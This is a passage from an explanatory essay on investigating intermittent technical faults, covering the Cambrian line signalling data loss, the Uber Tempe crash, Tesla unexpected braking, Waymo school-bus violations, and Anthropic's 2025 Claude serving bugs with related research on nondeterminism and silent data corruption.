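RAIB called database corruption the "probable" cause, its term for a factor that is highly likely but not certain. It could not rule out that the thread stopped because of an unidentified software fault, a timing problem, electromagnetic interference or a disturbance in the power supply. It also could not determine how the data became corrupt. Someone could have changed a character while working on the database, although the maintenance journal had no entry for such work. The corruption could also have come from a read or write error, or from a storage fault, possibly caused by cosmic radiation.

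"Probable" is a fair description, because the tests in Wales and France point to the same mechanism and no alternative has comparable support. But corrupt data would have stopped the thread only when a server restarted or took over from the other, and RAIB did not establish when that had happened. The thread may have been stopped for days by the time the radio block centre restarted. As long as nobody edited a restriction, the system would have seemed normal and trains would have received the right limits.

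### Failings that did not depend on the trigger

RAIB could be much more definite about the design. European rules required the equipment sending speed limits to trains to fail dangerously only about once in a billion hours. The server met a lower standard, so Ansaldo's designers added the signallers' check of the display. Trains would run without restrictions only if the upload failed and the signallers missed it. A fault tree would put these two events under an AND gate, but they were not independent, because the upload and the display both relied on the Operation thread.

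The designers had intended the check to be independent, but nobody wrote that down as a requirement. Engineers in France prepared the software specification from system requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the program. Neither document specified a separate data path for the display, so RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know it was needed. The hazard analysis did cover the risk of a wrong display, and it included a requirement that the display always match the data in the radio block centre. The test meant to confirm this did not include a stopped thread or any other failure that would cause a mismatch.

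The program also lacked ordinary protections. It did not check data from the database before using it, and it raised no alarm for the signallers when a thread encountered an error it could not handle.

The safety case, the documents arguing that the system was safe to use, relied on work for a French high-speed line that was due to use the same server. That line's design was unfinished. Its engineers later moved temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart. They did this for convenience and removed the danger without knowing about it. Nobody made the change in Wales, where Ansaldo considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the display.

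Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, came close to finding the problem. It raised an observation in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the server. It closed the observation after Ansaldo sent it a review by SNCF, the French state railway, but SNCF had done that review before the French system was complete. Network Rail also had a duty to examine the requirements, but RAIB thought Network Rail probably lacked the experience to do so rigorously.

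These findings would hold even if something other than a corrupt database had stopped the thread. Engineers could also correct the weakness without knowing the trigger, as with the filter on Qantas 72. In RAIB's view, either a separate path for the display's data or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the loss of the restrictions.

### What to record before a fault occurs

The Dali's voyage recorder stored the ship's movements but nothing about the control circuit that failed. The logs saved at Machynlleth had a similar gap. They covered the messages between computers, but the failure was inside one of the computers.

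A few small records of internal state would have supplied most of the missing information. If the server had logged every few seconds that each thread was still working, investigators would have known when the Operation thread stopped, and a break in those entries could have triggered an alarm. An automatic record of each unexpected error, with the data the program was reading at the time, would probably have identified the corrupt entry. A log of which server was in charge would have shown when control switched. These records need to go to storage that a restart does not clear, preferably on another machine.

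Records of normal operation also matter. The maintenance log showed that the server had sent all the restrictions correctly after a restart on 27 September, so any corruption must have occurred in the next 22 days. A recorder that stored data only after an alarm would not have narrowed the period in this way, and there was no alarm on 19 October.

On the Circle Line, the list of failures did not include what else was nearby. Such a list should include the positions of everything that was nearby and working at the time, or be easy to combine with them. SMRT had this information, but in logs that took time to extract, so the analysts had to use station video instead. They could combine the video with the list only because both included times and places.

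It is hard to know in advance which records will matter, and the choice of logs at Machynlleth showed that past usefulness is a poor guide. John Raymond, a director at the signalling company Thales, told London Reconnections that twenty years earlier nobody would have paid to store a count of how often a level crossing had gone up and down, but that storing data now costs almost nothing. This is a reason to keep records that nobody has needed yet.

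Staff also need instructions for the moment of failure, when they are under pressure to get trains moving. RAIB recommended a procedure for capturing data during any recovery on the Cambrian lines, and asked that regular downloads be considered. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), listed this as implemented in May 2021 (*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, ORR, 2021). RAIB had also asked for a technical solution to ensure that the right restrictions are in place after a restart. The regulator did not close that recommendation until March 2024 (*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, Stewart, 2024). In the meantime, under a procedure introduced after the incident, control-centre staff used the maintenance log to check that the restrictions had loaded after each restart, instead of relying on the flags alone.

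## Automated driving: Uber, Tesla and Waymo

Hitachi's engineers could work out how the Machynlleth server had failed because its program consisted of rules that somebody had written. Part of an automated car's software is trained instead, and it contains no such rules for engineers to read.

An automated driving system turns sensor readings into steering and braking in four steps. Perception finds objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and labels each one, for example as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Tracking links successive sightings of the same object to work out its speed and direction. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and speed for the car.

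Developers almost always train the perception step. People label the objects in a large set of recorded scenes, and training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network, until the network's output matches the labels. Developers often also train the prediction step, using recordings of how road users moved. Tracking and planning have relied more on written rules, though some newer systems use one network for all four steps.

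An engineer can print every weight in a network and repeat its arithmetic, but no single weight represents a rule such as "a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian", so the engineer cannot trace a wrong label to a faulty line of code. The engineer can change the scene a little at a time, by removing the bicycle or brightening the street, and note when the label changes. These tests may reveal what triggered the error, but they do not show how the network will label untested scenes.

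### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The system had stored its own labels, predictions and plans, which gave investigators a better record than any Toyota had kept. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the sequence:

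| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Clear of the SUV | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
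| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Recognizes an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path but discarded them whenever the object's label changed, so after each change it had no record that the woman was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software also based its prediction on a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane, so the software repeatedly predicted that she would travel alongside the SUV. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

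At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. This started one second of "action suppression", in which the software held back braking while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent braking. The operator got no warning until the second was over. Even then, the software was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

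### Written rules and a trained classifier

The changing labels came from the classifier, which was almost certainly a trained one, although the NTSB describes its output and not how Uber built it. The rest of the sequence followed rules and design choices that engineers could read and change:

| Behaviour in the crash | Source | After Uber's changes |
|---|---|---|
| The label kept changing | Classifier | New software labelled her correctly in a simulation |
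| A new label erased her earlier positions | Written rule | The software keeps them |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no crossing goal | Written rule | Crossing mid-block is a possible goal |
| Braking waited one second | Written rule | No delay |
| No hard braking unless it could prevent the collision | Written rule | The system also brakes hard to reduce an impact |
| Volvo's own automatic braking was off | Design choice | It stays on |

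Nothing in the log explains why the system labelled the woman wrongly. The NTSB wrote that it never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But in the NTSB's description of the software, the crosswalk affected the path predicted for people already labelled as pedestrians, so that rule does not explain the wrong labels.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the crash. The system limited how hard the SUV could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, the SUV had to start braking about two seconds before impact to stop within those limits. If it had started at 1.2 seconds, it would still have hit the pedestrian at a little over 30 mph, or a little over 20 mph with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed.

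Two seconds before impact, the label was "bicycle", which was close to the truth. If the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, it would have had about three seconds of data showing something crossing the road. The rule that erased those positions was therefore at least as harmful as the labels. It was also much easier to correct, because keeping an object's history helps with any wrong label, whatever its cause. Airbus was similarly able to change the filter on the A330 without knowing why the data unit had failed.

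The NTSB's probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and it mentions none of the above. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. In late 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

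Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained its operators to take over in such situations, so their interventions may have hidden how often the software would have failed without them.

Uber suspended its road tests after the crash. When it resumed them in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the speed to 25 mph. The technology involved in the crash is now outdated, and some companies have since removed the operator from their cars.

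### Replaying a crash with new software

Uber also tested whether its changes would have prevented the crash. Engineers ran the September 2018 version of the software in a simulation of the street, with the woman in her recorded positions. The software labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked early enough to avoid her.

In log replay, engineers feed recorded inputs into a changed system to see what it does. In the simplest version, they play back the original camera, radar and lidar data and compare the new labels with the old ones. This works well for perception, because changing a label does not change the recorded sensor data. Engineers should also run the old software on the same data. If it does not fail again, the replay is missing something that the failure needed, and a clean run by the new version is little evidence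 that the problem is fixed.

Replay becomes unreliable once the changed system acts differently from the recorded one. Suppose the new software starts braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared. Two seconds later, the car is 6 metres behind its recorded position and about 13 mph slower, so the recorded images show the street from the wrong place. Engineers can generate new images in a simulator, but the result depends on how realistic those images are.

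The other road users are a harder problem, because they were responding to what the original car did. About a second before the impact in Tempe, the woman looked over her shoulder towards the SUV. If it had braked earlier, she might have stopped, hurried or turned back. In a replay that uses her recorded positions, she keeps walking whatever the car does.

The pedestrian's reaction matters more for some simulation results than for others. In Uber's simulation, the SUV began braking more than four seconds before impact and could have stopped with tens of metres to spare, so her reaction would hardly have mattered. Volvo separately simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber had left it on. It tried 20 variations of her walking speed and angle, assuming that she walked in a straight line at a constant pace and that the sensors were perfect. The SUV avoided her in 17 and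 hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17 cases, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so some might have ended in a collision if she had frozen in the road.

Developers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that respond to the car. This removes the contradiction but adds another model that may be wrong, especially about how people behave in emergencies. Developers can also run new software in a moving car without letting it control anything. This provides new data, but other road users can't respond to decisions the car does not carry out.

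Uber's test was also limited because its engineers had spent months studying this crash. Avoiding it was the minimum to expect of the new software, and is little evidence that the software would avoid a cyclist in the rain or a child behind a parked van.

### Tesla's unexplained braking

Tesla owners reported a much milder failure, for which there is no public log like Uber's. On 16 February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into reports that Model 3 and Model Y cars slowed sharply on clear roads while a driver-assistance system controlled their speed. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and no crashes, and estimates that the inquiry covers 416,000 cars. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data, it had 758 complaints.

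NHTSA closed the inquiry, which covered 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026. By then the agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731, according to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Typically, a car travelling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, with nothing ahead of it in its lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

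NHTSA did not identify a mechanism. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar does not register shadows, so removing it may have taken away a useful check, although radar also produces false alarms.

If shadows did set off the braking, an owner would have had little chance of repeating it on purpose. An hour later the sun would have moved and the car would take a slightly different line through the bend, so the network would receive different images even if the driver saw the same empty road. A workshop test would have been no more likely to reproduce the failure, because the trigger was in the scene, not in a part of the car. The best way to repeat it would be to replay the original images through the same version of the software, which an owner could not do.

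Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 that addressed the unexpected braking, but complaints to NHTSA still more than doubled between mid-February and early May. Owners may have been reporting older events, and the regulator noted that complaints coincided with publicity, including the opening of its own inquiry, so the increase does not show that the updates failed.

Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reduced publicity may explain part of this, but a drop this large suggests that the braking became less common. The drop does not show which software change was responsible.

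NHTSA closed the inquiry without requiring any action from Tesla, because it had found no collisions and considered the hazard low. It stated that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety defect.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In autumn 2025, some of its cars in Atlanta and Austin slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing and their stop arms were out. In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street at the time, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

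Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers complete themselves. Its software already had a feature to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that a waiting Waymo was obstructing the bus and moved the car out of the way.

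Waymo noticed the first such event, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes. Between 5 and 17 November, they sent out an update so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. In December, Waymo classed the update as a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

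The explanation is plausible but may not cover every case. When NHTSA opened an inquiry in October, it reasoned that, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, earlier incidents were likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, according to Education Week (2026). The August release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

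### Violations after the recall

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, and that it refused Austin's request to suspend service near schools. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped running at the times covered by the request and developed a fix.

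Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the first 19 violations reported by the Austin school district came after Waymo sent the district a letter on 5 November reassuring it about the cars' software. Those five are weak evidence that the software fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. A violation on 1 December, reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, is stronger evidence because every car had the fix by then.

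*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) puts the district's count at 24 by mid-January; Education Week gave 23. That is four or five more in a period that included the winter holidays, compared with 14 in about 11 weeks of school before 5 November. The numbers are small, but they do not show a clear fall. They also omit how many stopped buses the cars met, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

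One of the January cases had a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus.

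This failure had a different cause from the autumn failure, though the two look the same from outside. Here a person gave the car false information, while the September explanation involved a mistaken prediction about blocking a bus. The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this failure. Counting violations therefore cannot show whether a particular repair worked unless someone also finds the cause of each one.

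In March 2026 the NTSB was investigating this case together with the other Austin incidents and had not determined a probable cause. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company said the remedy was complete. The agency will assess the remedy and try to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports" (quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

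Waymo told The Straits Times that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It had received 12 between late September and mid-November 2025, so several months of school without one would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, but it relies on the company's own account and depends on how consistently police issue citations. It also does not show whether the improvement came from the cars' software, the remote agents or something else.

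### How retraining differs from replacing a part

Retraining a network to correct its response to school buses can also alter its response to fire engines or parked vans, because the network uses many of the same weights for every scene. By contrast, when engineers replaced the amplifier on the Coastal Inspiration, they left the rest of the ship as it was. Replacing a part is unlikely to affect unrelated equipment such as the rudder, though it can give false reassurance, as the Atlantic Huron's new parts did.

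An overall score can hide such changes. Suppose engineers replay 100,000 recorded scenes, and the old network gets 1,000 wrong while the retrained one gets 800 wrong. The new network may have corrected 300 mistakes and made 100 new ones. Only a scene-by-scene comparison would reveal the 100 new mistakes, and someone would have to judge whether any of them is more dangerous than the mistakes that were corrected. A new failure that occurs once in a million scenes would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in the set.

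Waymo's August release shows that a change in one step can cause problems in another, whether or not the change involved retraining. The recall report does not specify how Waymo made the new prediction method or the correction. The correction sounds like a changed priority in planning, which engineers could have written as a rule that the car must stay still while a school bus's signals are active.

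A written rule is easier to verify than a retrained network because engineers can read it and check that nothing in the planner overrides it. But it works only if the car correctly recognizes the signals, and on 12 January the car had to request help recognizing them. Recognition still needs statistical testing, with many buses in different light, weather and traffic. In December 2025 Waymo tested its software with the Austin district's buses, which at least let engineers repeat a scene and see how the car behaved.

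Replaying the recordings of the autumn violations would be a good first test of the November correction. It could show that the new software keeps the car still where the old software had moved it. But it could not show whether the car now blocks buses that need it to move. In the recordings the Waymo has already driven off, so in the replay the bus would pass through the place where the car is now standing.

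A retrained system that passes these tests could still have failures too rare for them to reveal, and driving enough miles to rule those out could take years. A company can reduce the risk sooner by limiting where the system operates. Waymo did this in April 2026 after recalling cars that could drive into standing water on fast roads. NHTSA recorded that the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing the software remedy. In another recall, for cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones, NHTSA noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

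Anyone can check whether a car is on a freeway without knowing how its neural network works, but a restriction on freeway driving protects people only while it is in force. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States and filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, but had not yet finished the software remedy.

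## Claude in 2025: three intermittent faults in serving a language model

A fault in the software that runs a network can change its behavior, just as retraining can. In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had become worse, while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in serving, which means running a finished model for its users. The company wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

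A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its answers depend on both its trained weights and the serving software, which directs each request to a server, runs the arithmetic and picks each token. Anthropic ran Claude on three types of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs) and offered it both directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A fault on one type of chip or in one service could give some customers worse answers while others, using the same weights, got normal ones.

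| Fault | Began | Models affected | Share of requests | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix began 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Wrong selection of likely tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | No figure | Rolled back from 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus) |

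### Requests on the wrong servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a window of a million tokens, and from 5 August its routing software mistakenly sent them a few ordinary, short requests. The answers were worse, though Anthropic did not explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers.

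The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. One person could therefore get a run of bad answers while a colleague got none. If the software had routed every request independently, a user who sent 20 requests at the worst hour's misrouting rate would have had a 97% chance of at least one bad answer, and almost everyone would have noticed an occasional lapse.

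About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Users who compared their experiences were therefore often describing different systems.

### Thai characters in English answers

The second fault was a configuration error on the TPU servers. An optimization meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely in the context. Someone who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

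Willison (2025), a software developer, noted that the Opus models had been affected for 56.5 hours. In its first notice, which Willison also quoted, Anthropic blamed a rollout of its "inference stack" (its serving software). Sonnet 4 had the same problem for several more days. Because a stray Thai word is easy to recognize, Anthropic could add an automatic test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

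### How the most likely token went missing

The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability. The program keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to reach a combined threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the program should always take the most probable token.

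In December 2024, Anthropic found that on TPUs the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and added a workaround. The underlying cause was mixed precision. Claude calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but part of the TPU natively uses 32-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Operations that should have identified the same token as the most probable could then identify different ones.

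As a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4012. Near that value, the 16-bit format can store only multiples of 1/512, so it rounds the number to 0.4004. If one step takes 0.4012 as the highest probability, and the next step keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least that high, the second step discards the top token.

By August 2025, engineers had traced the mismatch to a compiler setting that permits extra precision and is on by default; the compiler was working as designed. They then rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch, and took out the December workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

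But the workaround had also been hiding another fault. To save time, the program used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens without an exact sort. It should make mistakes only on the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter, but for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

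This fault was hard to observe because, like a Heisenbug, it changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Compilers often optimize neighbouring operations together, so adding a line to inspect one value may change the instructions for the operations around it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Engineers eventually isolated the fault in a short test program, which they sent to the team that had developed the operation. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which suggested that the fault was in the version compiled for TPUs, not in the algorithm. Anthropic's engineers found that exact selection was no longer too slow to use, so they switched to it without waiting for a corrected compiler. They also moved some other operations to 32 bits.

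The diagnosis is more certain for some models than for others. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5. It rolled back Opus 3 because users' reports were compatible with the fault, and added that model to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), only on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back that model too, as a precaution. If Sonnet 4 improved afterwards, that would not show that the fault had affected it, especially because Anthropic was correcting two other faults in the same model at about the same time. On 9 September, according to a notice quoted by Willison, the company was still describing two bugs and listed Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 together under the second.

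### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks (sets of questions with known answers) and safety evaluations, and tried the change on a small group of users. Benchmarks are poor at detecting rare faults. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. Its score would vary by chance from one such set to another, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions went to a bad server and the model got every one of them wrong, the score would drop by only 0.64 points. The real drop would be smaller, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

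An evaluation can also miss a routing fault if its requests are not routed the same way as real traffic. When users complained, Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine change in load balancing.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to building tools for investigating complaints while preserving users' privacy. Of these measures, continuous testing would have helped most with the routing fault. It would help with a fault like the third only if the tests ran at the same batch sizes as real requests.

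### Why identical prompts give different answers

A different answer to the same prompt is weak evidence of a fault, because most language models are not repeatable even at temperature zero. The reason begins with how computers add. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer may have to round after each addition. Take a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

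(1,230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding 4 again gives 1,230.

1,230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Both orders are valid, but the results differ. A language model does billions of such additions, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. The model then generates every later token from different text.

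The order of addition varied in practice with the size of the batch, which is the group of requests the program handles together. To keep the chip busy, the program splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. The user cannot see how busy the server is, so the answer appears to change for no reason. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel parts of a chip finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives evidence against this. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time.

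To measure the effect, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

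The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, even if that leaves part of the chip idle. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 with the first repeatable version. The researchers cut this to 42 seconds by improving one component. That is still about 60% longer than the ordinary software took, but they had made little effort to optimize the repeatable version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source serving program, adopted the same approach.

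*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors, like batch size, change a model's answers. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain. To replay a bad answer exactly, an investigator therefore needs a record of the hardware and the batch as well as the prompt. Diagnosis would be much easier if serving were repeatable, because any difference between two runs would then indicate a real change or a fault.

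### Comparing the serving software with a reference

The most direct way to tell a serving fault from a change in the model is to run the same weights on slower, simpler software that engineers trust. If the bad answers disappear, the serving software is probably at fault; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be in the weights or the prompt. Claude's users could not do this because its weights are not public, but they could compare platforms. The corrupted output never appeared on Bedrock or Vertex AI, which would be odd if Anthropic had replaced the model everywhere.

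*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines faults of this kind in SGLang and vLLM, two popular serving programs. One fault in vLLM cut the benchmark score of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% without any error message. Given a food order of $15, $3 and $2, the model reached a subtotal of $20 on the reference software but added $15 three times on vLLM. Developers pursued wrong explanations for months before finding a mistake in how vLLM limited the range of earlier text the model could use.

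Of the 70 resolved cases in the study, about half came from model-specific code or from kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic. Another 19% involved no logical mistake and came purely from limited precision. In about half of the cases, developers found the cause by comparing the program with a reference.

Ekka automates that comparison. It runs both programs on the same prompts, matches their internal components and compares the intermediate results. Since rounding alone makes the results differ, it calculates an error ratio for each component:

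error ratio = (distance of the serving program's result from the full-precision reference) ÷ (distance of the low-precision reference from the full-precision reference)

If the two distances are 0.03 and 0.02, the ratio is 1.5, which rounding might explain. If the next component gives 0.40 and 0.02, the ratio is 20. Ekka searches for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. On a benchmark of real faults, its first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case.

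The method needs a correct reference and a failure that occurs while the tool is recording. It would not have found Claude's routing fault, because that fault was not in the arithmetic. With the compiler fault, recording the intermediate values might have made the failure disappear.

### Processors that compute wrongly without an alarm

The comparison also assumes that the chips calculate correctly. Sometimes a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Error correction in memory chips does not detect mistakes made during a calculation. Particle strikes, one suspect on Qantas 72, cause some of these errors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes such strikes as comparatively rare on the ground and points to manufacturing defects and ageing as another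 source of errors.

Corruption during training can end up in a model's weights and affect every copy of the model, whereas corruption during serving affects the answers from one machine. Checking the serving software later would not reveal corruption in the weights.

During 54 days of training a model on about 16,000 graphics processors, Meta had six interruptions that it attributed to silent corruption. That averages about one per processor every 400 years, but a few defective chips probably caused most of the errors, as unit 4167 did on Qantas's A330s. The average also excludes any corruption that nobody noticed. Google estimated that silent corruption affected its Gemini training every week or two.

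*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn after they failed its tests. The researchers paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from faulty hardware.

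Most of the damage was small. Each training step calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the weights. On the worst server, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. The weights on the faulty servers slowly drifted from the correct ones, but the training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked almost the same, so an engineer watching only the loss would have missed the problem.

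The exception occurred when the researchers further trained an existing model on question-answering tasks. On one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model answered none of the questions on one task correctly, while the model trained on the healthy server answered 91% correctly. The loss jumped similarly on two other servers, but earlier in training, and it recovered.

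Checking the results more closely also made the errors rarer. One server produced wrong gradients at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but hardly ever made an error when they compared results inside each step, probably because the extra checks left the chips less busy.

Altenbernd and colleagues instead created errors deliberately, by flipping bits during matrix multiplications on a fault-free processor. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, measurably affected how well the model learned. Flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half, while flipping the top exponent bit can multiply it by about 10³⁸. Errors did the most harm in the backward pass, the stage that calculates the gradient. Repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update largely removed the damage.

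That remedy works when the error is gone by the second attempt. A chip that fails whenever it runs hot could fail again, so Ma and colleagues suggest having a second machine repeat a sample of the work. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports a protection method that kept training on course with 100,000 corrupted values, enough to make unprotected training break down. With ten corrupted values, the method added between 1.65% and 6.76% overhead, depending on the model. Both injection studies are better evidence of what errors do than of how often they occur, because the researchers chose the error rate.

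### Later inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its programming agent, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Engineers had added a way to trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer, which Anthropic had lacked. They found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a fault in how the program restricted the choice of tokens had made Codex switch languages mid-sentence. Other complaints concerned a feature that summarizes a conversation when the context window is nearly full and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions used it, and in the team's tests, performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose.

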